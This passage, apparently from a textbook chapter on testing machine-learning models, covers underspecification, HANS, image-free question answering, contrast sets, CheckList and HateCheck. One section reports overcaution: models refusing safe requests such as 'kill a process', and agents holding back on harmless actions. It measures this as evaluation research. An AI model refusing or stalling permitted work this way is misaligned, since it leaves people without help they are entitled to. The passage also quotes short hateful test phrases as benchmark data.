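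None of the copies scored above 4% on false inferences from passives. So the seed affected how much a copy relied on word overlap for some constructions, but for others every copy learned the wrong rule. Even the best copies did only modestly better than guessing on most kinds of item, so none had clearly learned the intended rule.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem well beyond language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The set of these models resembles the version space in machine teaching, except that the models only have to score about equally well, not fit every example. If they behave differently on other kinds of case, the training data don't determine which rule the model learns, and something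 as arbitrary as a random seed may decide it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour the shortcut. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected doctors' judgements, which may have been based on information missing from the photographs, so a model that did not use the marks would have done worse on the held-out data. Retraining such a model should produce the same fault each time. When a procedure is underspecified, a model with the intended rule would score as well as the others, but training may not find it.

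"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests for underspecification by retraining models with different seeds and checking whether their scores vary on special tests. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images did not easily explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for ten skin-condition models. Their accuracy seemed to vary on some skin types, but chance could account for the variation on most of these.

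A pass on a behavioural test applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the model with the same data and code, the new copy needs testing again, even if its held-out accuracy hasn't changed.

### How newer models do on inference

Larger language models did better on HANS, but they still made more errors when the premise didn't entail the hypothesis. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave models eight worked examples from MNLI and then 600 HANS items. GPT-4 scored 97% on entailed items and 64% on non-entailed ones. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 92% and 81%. Asking the models to analyse the grammar step by step often made the results worse. On the non-entailed items, GPT-4's score fell from 64% to 58%, and an older GPT-3 model's fell from 82% to 2%.

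HANS remains difficult for small models and for those trained on little data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on HANS items where lexical overlap misleads. A method for finding shortcuts and training against them raised the HANS score to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points across three seeds. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed items right, which is worse than guessing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scores 52.3% on HANS. These results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

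*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) is a better guide to what larger models can do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, but none from Anthropic or Google. They wrote new inference items based on text from after 1 September 2026, so the models could not have memorised them. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. The models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without those cues, so they can evidently draw simple inferences without help from words like "not".

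They can use the cues too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words from the items and measured how much of each model's performance survived, after allowing for guessing:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance).

Removing all nouns destroys much of a sentence's meaning but leaves "not" and "never" in place. The models then kept 50–75% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the items without cues. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the negations, and the seven models tested this way kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the items without cues (62–74%). This is strong evidence that the models relied on the cues when the nouns were missing. It doesn't show that they need the cues when the sentences are intact, since someone who knows what "implies" means might also guess from a "not" if half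 the words were gone.

Most of the new items had only one human labeller, and the two styles differ in more than their cues. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't reliably remove cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often label model-written hypotheses correctly without the premise.

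### Questions about images that are not there

The closest recent counterpart to the hypothesis-only classifier is a model that answers questions about a picture without seeing it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. They often described details of the missing image without mentioning that they hadn't been given one.

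The 70–80% figure is not corrected for guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. By Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's formula, it kept 52% of its performance above chance, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model could not see images, its score is clearly a false pass. The result doesn't show that the multimodal models also ignored the X-rays.

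Some of this image-free success comes from legitimate knowledge. *MMGist* (2026) found that models could answer 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, from the text alone, either because the wording of the question or its options revealed the answer or because the question asked for facts the models had already learned. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models averaged 51.5% without the images, compared with 25.9% for guessing. Most of their correct answers came from knowledge of the subject, eliminating options or luck. A model that answers from knowledge may understand the subject very well, but its answer isn't evidence that it can read the picture.

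The wording of the check also affects the result. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. They think the model picks up subtler patterns when the question assumes an image, but they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. Benchmark authors who screen out bad questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss many.

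Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions in the three benchmarks they tried. On what remained of MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, the three models still scored between 67% and 73%. They had failed all of these questions without the images, so they must have used the images to answer many of them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that the filter overcorrects. As with the hard items in SNLI, the text of the remaining questions tends to suggest a wrong answer, so a model that relies even partly on the text will do worse on them than on a fair sample.

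Benchmark authors can also try to write better questions from the start. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), openly available models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on a new benchmark's basic questions when the images were removed. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark and includes one check without the image and another without the question.

Other tests replace the image with a different one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) swaps an X-ray for one that calls for the opposite answer and measures how often the model's answer changes. A model that answers from the text alone gives the same answer for both X-rays.

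## Contrast sets: small changes that alter the right answer

A tester changes only the detail that the right answer depends on and sees whether the model's answer changes too. Linguists call two examples that differ in this way a minimal pair. The idea is old, and swapping an X-ray for one that calls for the opposite answer is a new use of it. The best-known minimal pairs in AI come from a test about pronouns.

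### Winograd's twin sentences

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Terry Winograd used this example in his 1972 thesis. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such sentence pairs, as a better test of understanding than Turing's. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

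Levesque planned to show a program one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and ask what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the nearer noun is right about one twin and wrong about the other, so on average it scores 50%. The same goes for any cue that both twins share. The changed word alone could still reveal the answer, so Levesque barred pairs in which it obviously goes with only one of the nouns. This rule excludes a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. Both twins also had to sound so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity. Davis, who wrote most of the pairs, completed about three an hour, and the public collection holds only about 150.

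At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions taken from books and newspapers, which were somewhat easier to collect. On the test itself, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar questions reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November. People score around 95%.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the Winograd Schema Challenge had not measured common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task. Word associations had also proved hard to keep out, and other researchers found that simple ones were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard version. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

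Testers had also been marking each sentence separately, which wastes the main advantage of having twins. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model got both twins right. They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training it on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 similar items written by crowd workers. It got 89.7% of the sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs. The test had 272 sentences in 136 pairs, so RoBERTa got 28 sentences wrong and failed 28 pairs. It therefore got exactly one twin right in every failed pair, which means it chose the same noun both times despite the changed word.

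Elazar and colleagues also deleted both nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa still solved 40.4% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. It may have memorised some of the answers, since the original sentence about a trophy and a suitcase is widespread on the web.

In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues left out the extra training, replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the changed word. The model then had to choose between, say, "large" and "small". Six models solved between 8% and 21% of the WinoGrande pairs. Elazar and colleagues describe this as random performance, but it is worse than guessing, because the models chose the same word for both twins in 76–90% of pairs and random guesses would match in only half. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result now matters mainly as an argument for marking pairs together.

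### How to build and score a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues generalised the twin-sentence method in 2020. The people who made a test list what it is meant to cover. For a test of deception, the list might include intentions, false beliefs and consent. They then make the smallest edit to an ordinary test item that changes something on the list, which usually changes the right answer too. Experts check the new answers. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

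The edits are small so that each new version keeps the original's patterns of wording. If "secretly" appears in both the deceptive and the honest version of a story, the cue-word rule must get one of them wrong. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made the test write the edits, because crowd workers may not know exactly what it is meant to measure. They also advise against choosing edits because a particular model fails them, as adversarial search does, since this would tailor the test to that model's quirks.

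Formally, the local decision boundary around an item x is

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where x′ is another possible input, y′ is its right answer, d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is a small limit. Despite the name, this is not a line but a collection of nearby cases with their right answers. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from it. A model is consistent on the set if its answer equals y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x), and its contrast consistency is the share of sets on which this holds. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two stories, so Gardner and colleagues leave d to expert judgement.

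Consistency depends heavily on the size of the sets. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets every item right in a set of five with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. If its errors cluster, so that it gets every item wrong in some sets and every item right in the rest, its consistency is 90%. If no set contains more than one error, its consistency is 50%. A consistency score therefore means little without the number of items per set and the ordinary accuracy.

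In a simple pair from the deception lesson, Mary gives John a true but misleading reply to hide her date with Valentino, then gives the same reply in a version where she has no such date to hide. Like the original story alone, the pair exposes the false-statement and cue-word rules but not the outcome rule. It also doesn't expose the silly rule that a story is deceptive if it mentions a date.

### Ten existing tests with edited items

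Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the state of the art at the time. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. Edits to sentence structure took 10 to 15 minutes each.

| Dataset | Ordinary test | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (numbers in a text) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
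| MC-TACO (how long or how often things happen) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English (which word a phrase belongs to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 (sentences about two photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES (which event came first) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
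| IMDb (whether a film review is positive) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (whether an argument supports a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points, depending on the dataset. These drops aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets use different scoring methods and the sets differ in size. The edited items might also be harder. To check, team members who hadn't written the items tried at least 100 from each of four datasets, before and after editing. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets. The largest human drop was on Quoref, so harder questions probably explain some of the model's 15-point drop there.

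The sentence-structure result is the most informative. The phrase beginning "with" describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The program got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions right, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs and exactly one right in 76%. Since there are usually only two sensible readings, it was mostly choosing the same one whatever came after "with". A program of the same design scores 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure.

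Testers can also label each edit by what it changes. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step but only 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Separate scores for each type of edit give a better idea of where the model's rule goes wrong than a single score does.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model departs from the intended rule near some item, but as with any finite test, a pass can't show that the model follows the rule there. Passing is even weaker evidence about cases far from the original items. If a company's stories contain no misleading true statements, its contrast sets will include one only if an expert thinks to edit a story to create it.

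### When the edits create new cues

A year later, *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) examined when edits remove cues and when they add them. It starts from the strict standard that, in a test of language understanding, no single simple feature, such as the presence of a word, should by itself help predict the answer. For yes-or-no questions, half of the items containing any given word should have the answer "yes". A competent reader knows that "amazing", which usually signals a good review, can also appear in a bad one.

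To see how writers' habits break this standard, suppose a writer draws items from an unbiased source but throws out some of those that contain a certain word and have the answer "no". If r is the probability of throwing out such an item, the share of "yes" among the remaining items with that word is

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Whether anyone would notice the imbalance depends on how often the word occurs. The usual test statistic is z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of occurrences. For 100 occurrences, z is about 0.5, which could easily be chance. For 10,000, z is about 5.3, which is too large to attribute to chance. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore makes the cue easier to detect but doesn't weaken it.

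A version of this test, applied to SNLI, picks out many more words than earlier studies had found, including "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral hypothesis. To see whether models use such weak cues, the team gave a trained model single words with no other text. The words most strongly tied to an answer raised the model's probability of giving that answer by 8 to 15 points more than the words least tied to it did. The team acknowledges that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this result doesn't settle how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

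The theory also suggests that edits should change the right answer only about half the time, because if every edit changes it, the edits can become cues themselves. The proof assumes that features and edits are independent, which is never true of real text, so the 2021 paper offers this as a guideline. Results from the older contrast sets fit the theory fairly well. In BoolQ, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the word cues disappeared. In IMDb, every edit changed the answer, and the cues were about as common as before.

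In one IMDb review, the writer "felt quite sick by the end", which the edited version changes to "felt quite happy". A model that only counts pleasant and unpleasant words could classify both versions correctly, so the 77.8% consistency on IMDb is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

Mary's pair has the same fault, since "date" appears only in the deceptive version. Two more versions fix it. In one, she tries to mislead John, but a friend has already told him about the date. In the other, she mishears his question as "How is Valentino?" and misleads him by accident.

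| Version | Intention rule (intended) | False-statement and cue-word rules | Outcome rule | "Date" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date last night, John misled | deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive | deceptive |
| No date | not deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive |
| Date, but John already knows | deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive |
| Date, but Mary misheard | not deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive | deceptive |

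Every shortcut now fails the set, although the "date" rule still gets three of the four items right.

The strict standard doesn't suit every test, because some words come close to settling the answer. In sentence structure, "of" almost always belongs with a noun. In a story about deception, "she lied to him" is good evidence of deception, and a test that made the phrase uninformative would contain a lot of strange stories. The standard makes more sense for words like "date", which have no particular connection with the concept.

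### Everyday concepts

Some tests use minimal pairs to examine named concepts. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) covers concepts such as left and right, friend and enemy, and help and hinder. Each item has two contexts and two statements, and the model has to match each statement to its context. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali. He turns left in one context and right in the other, and the statements place the piano to his right or to his left. A model can't succeed by rating one statement as more likely regardless of context, because each statement is right in only one context. Matching only one of the two correctly earns half a point, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%.

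The dataset has 4,374 items from 11 areas of knowledge. People scored 95.1% overall, and the best of 20 openly available models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1%. Some areas were much harder for the models than for people:

| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Social relations | 76% | 86% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics (such as rolling or sliding) | 71% | 92% | 83% |
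| Physical relations (such as bigger or smaller) | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | 62% | 75% | 96% |

Swapping in different names and objects, which should make no difference, changed the scores of two models by about 7 points. Models also did better on items where a crude comparison of word meanings pointed to the right answer, while this made little difference to people's scores. So the design blocks shortcuts that rely on one statement alone, but not all those that rely on loose associations between statement and context.

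Scores depended heavily on how the models were questioned. MPT-7B, a small model, scored 73% when Ivanova and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the statements in each context. It scored 2% when they asked it to rate each combination from 1 to 5 and counted ties as wrong, apparently because it kept giving the same rating. The low score seems to come from the rating task rather than a failure to grasp the concepts. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

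A model's score also depends on how similar the wrong alternative is to the right one. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested 521 concepts in 17 languages with pairs such as "A toaster is used for heating food" and the same sentence about something else. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model tested, did well when the alternative was a wren but much worse when it was a coffee maker or a refrigerator. It also did worse in languages with less training data, although the concepts were the same. One of the paper's measures compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which also depend on how common the words are. The sentence about a wren may get a lower probability partly because "wren" is a rare word, which makes high scores on the easy pairs even weaker evidence that the model grasped the concept.

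*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand meanings that come from the form of a sentence. Anyone who understands "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" knows that helping Emma would be harder. The test covers nine such patterns and swaps the names to catch models that always choose the first or the nearest one. GPT-5 interpreted most of the patterns correctly, while Llama 3.1 70B had trouble with some. The paper also follows two smaller models through training. They guessed at first and later became more accurate. In between, they relied on crude rules, such as always choosing the same person whichever order the names were in, and a single test score from that period could look like partial understanding.

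When Oba and Sugawara replaced the main words in four of the patterns with invented ones, Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The model had apparently relied heavily on familiar words. Invented words also make sentences odd, so the drop may exaggerate that reliance.

Sentences with the same form and different meanings are harder still. Hammering metal flat makes it flat, but burying scholars alive does not make them alive. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025), GPT-4o scored 88% on ordinary inferences from such patterns but 64% on a set that mixes lookalikes. People scored 90% and 83% in an earlier study. Training Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of generated examples raised its score from 57% to 66% on the ordinary items and from 33% (chance) to 39% on the lookalikes. A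 second small model gained 14 points on the ordinary items and one point on the lookalikes.

### Harmful requests and alarming words

A model trained to refuse harmful requests could instead learn to refuse requests that contain alarming words. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 contrasting requests that are unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program, as an example of a safe request. A model that reacts only to "kill" will treat this like a request for help with killing someone. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

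The test needs both safe and unsafe requests, because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the safe ones. Researchers often report results only for the safe requests, as in the over-refusal score that *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports results for both. A model that had just been trained to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests refused 9.2% of the safe requests and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

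*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of 18 frontier models' answers to biology questions, combines such figures into one index:

J = share of unsafe requests refused − share of safe requests refused.

A model that always refuses, never refuses or refuses at random scores about 0, and so does one that reacts only to words that both halves share. The model trained on fixed refusals scores 0.67 on XSTest, so it isn't reacting to alarming words alone, though it still answered about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In the biology study, the requests counted as unsafe are "dual-use", meaning they could serve good or harmful ends, so a low J there may reflect a more permissive policy and not a weaker grasp of harm.

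Models that act for users can err in the same two directions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) presents cases where an agent must either go ahead with an action or hold back. Across 30 model set-ups, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. They evidently recognise most dangerous cases, but also treat many harmless ones as dangerous. An agent that always went ahead would score 52.8%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide unless the two error rates are reported separately.

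Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harmful-text detector is the wrong tool, because a refusal to explain how to kill a process is harmless text. Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" works better, but misses refusals that are worded unusually. The labels can also be debatable, for example when a request concerns personal information that may or may not be public.

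Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model has the concept of harm. The paired requests share their alarming words, so they don't test harmful requests in mild language. The pairs have also been public since 2023, and a model may have learned from them to treat processes and balloons as exceptions. Refusal is also an imperfect sign of the model's judgement, because a model could recognise a request as harmless and refuse out of trained caution, or recognise it as harmful and help anyway.

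### Generated items and wrong labels

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could write good contrast sets. A program usually has to be able to do the task already before it can make an edit that changes the right answer. Language models have since become good enough to write many of these edits, but the test is less independent if the same model is then tested on it. GPT-5 wrote the sentences for CxMP, checked whether they matched the statements about them, and was then one of the models tested. If it got a pattern wrong, it may have filtered out the items that would have exposed the mistake, or given them the wrong answer. Its high score should therefore be discounted somewhat.

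Templates give researchers more control. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese test about time, checked for words that gave away the answer while generating items, and changed the vocabulary or templates when it found any. But templates also produce odd or trivial items. In one of Mackintosh and colleagues' sentences, getting a robot to succeed was tough, "let alone the knapsack". In many other items, the statement to be inferred almost repeated the original sentence.

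People can check a sample of the labels. One of Mackintosh's team judged 94 of 100 generated labels correct. For CxMP, the majority of three native speakers agreed with the answer key on 96.7% of 896 items, but on only 67.9% of those with sentences like "she kicked at the ball", which leave open whether she hit it. People are sometimes wrong where the key is right, however. In EWoK, many wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone is south of them after they turn around.

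Wrong labels distort scores more when testers count a set as correct only if every answer in it is marked correct. If 6% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 27% of sets of five contain at least one. A model that follows the intended rule perfectly would then get 94% of the items right but only 73% of the sets.

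## Capability checklists

A capability checklist starts from a list of things the model should be able to do. Testers write small tests for each one, whether or not the original data contain anything similar, so a checklist can cover gaps that contrast sets tend to inherit from the dataset they edit.

### The grid and its three types of test

The best-known version is CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues. They suggest ten capabilities to start with as rows: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and simple logic. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a model that judges whether a comment about an airline is positive, negative or neutral:

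- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about new routes shouldn't affect its rating.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive.

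Minimum functionality tests are modelled on unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. The other two types are modelled on metamorphic tests, which check how two outputs relate when nobody knows the right output for either. Testers can therefore use thousands of unlabelled real tweets. But, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, such a test doesn't check whether either answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change passes an invariance test.

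Templates let testers generate many sentences at once. Ribeiro and colleagues turn "I didn't love the food" into "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with a word list for each gap, and a program writes out every combination. Five negations, eight verbs and ten things give 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 sentences, all negative. A language model can help fill the lists. Given "I really ___ the flight", it produces "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

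### Failures behind good benchmark scores

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling, along with BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test, with an example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
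| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Swapping place names | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary test items containing a negation. Those items probably had other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template sentences lack. Some failures, though, are weak evidence about whether a model understood "not". BERT and RoBERTa failed more than 95% of the time on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, because their training data had only positive and negative labels.

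The same two models had beaten human accuracy on a benchmark that tests whether pairs of questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT nevertheless failed 98.0% of the pairs that differed only in whether someone eats before or after 10pm. On negation, RoBERTa always distinguished "a person who is not biased" from "a biased person", but it failed 88.6% of the time to match "a positive person" with "a person who is not negative". A model could get almost the same results by treating two questions as different whenever only one contains "not". A tester who had written only the first negation test would have concluded that RoBERTa understood negation perfectly.

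Swapping the word lists can also show what triggers a failure. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, a reading-comprehension version of BERT wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly picked the woman more often than the man, so the model was answering largely from stereotypes.

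### Testers with and without a list

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether the method helps people find bugs. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service, which already had its own negation tests and years of customer complaints to learn from. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. These revealed many bugs the team hadn't known about, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers helped the team write the code.

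A second study did have a control group. Eighteen people from industry and universities had two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on the Quora task using only minimum functionality tests. Six got no help, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
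| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list. Templates multiplied the cases per test by forty, but the rise from 5.5 bugs to 6.2 is too small to mean much with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a new rater reached nearly the same totals.

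### HateCheck

CheckList's suggested rows are language skills. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) made a checklist for a single disputed concept, hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. To choose the rows, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote abuse to condemn it, so they gave such quotations their own row.

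HateCheck includes 29 of 59 candidate tests. It excludes tests that need more context than one short English text and tests without an agreed answer, such as those on hateful jokes. Its labels are therefore clean, but it omits many boundary cases.

Eighteen rows contain hateful text and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. The harmless rows include reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, negated hate such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate to challenge it. The writers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. Five trained annotators judged every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed that case and all others from its template, which left 3,728 cases.

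They tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Row | Right answer | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hateful slurs | hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
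| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate | not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

Perspective caught every threat but also flagged nearly all the sentences that reject one. It seems to have reacted to hateful phrases regardless of context. It accepted almost all the harmless swearing, so rude words alone didn't trigger it. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate only because it called nearly everything harmless, including most of the threats. Overall, the BERT models got 63.2% and 60.2% of the cases right, below the 68.8% that a program would have scored by always answering "hateful".

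Even a single row can combine very different results. The first BERT model scored 39.5% on reclaimed slurs overall, but 100% on one slur and 0% on three others.

### The same checklist six years later

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current Chinese models in September 2026. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases was between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still got 27 of the 173 quoted-hate cases (16%) wrong, but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) had reported error rates of 77% to 94% on those cases for three older models. Some of the improvement may come from memorisation, since the cases have been public for years. Some specialised moderation tools still misclassify reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that one of them, WildGuard, flagged every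 reclaimed use it was tested on as harmful.

HateCheck's templates put seven groups into the same sentences, so Wang and Song could also check whether each model applied the same rule to every group. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, which its output described as personal dislike. The distinction may be partly justified, because "woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "trans person" draws attention to the group. But it doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

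Putting HateCheck's definition in the prompt narrowed these gaps slightly, to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though the change could be due to chance. Adding the definition also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list them.

All four models misclassified the same 26 cases. In 24 of these, the text abuses an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck doesn't count this as hate speech, but the models do. They are probably applying a broader definition that many people would share, so the failures reflect disagreement with HateCheck's definition more than poor comprehension.

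### What a completed grid leaves out

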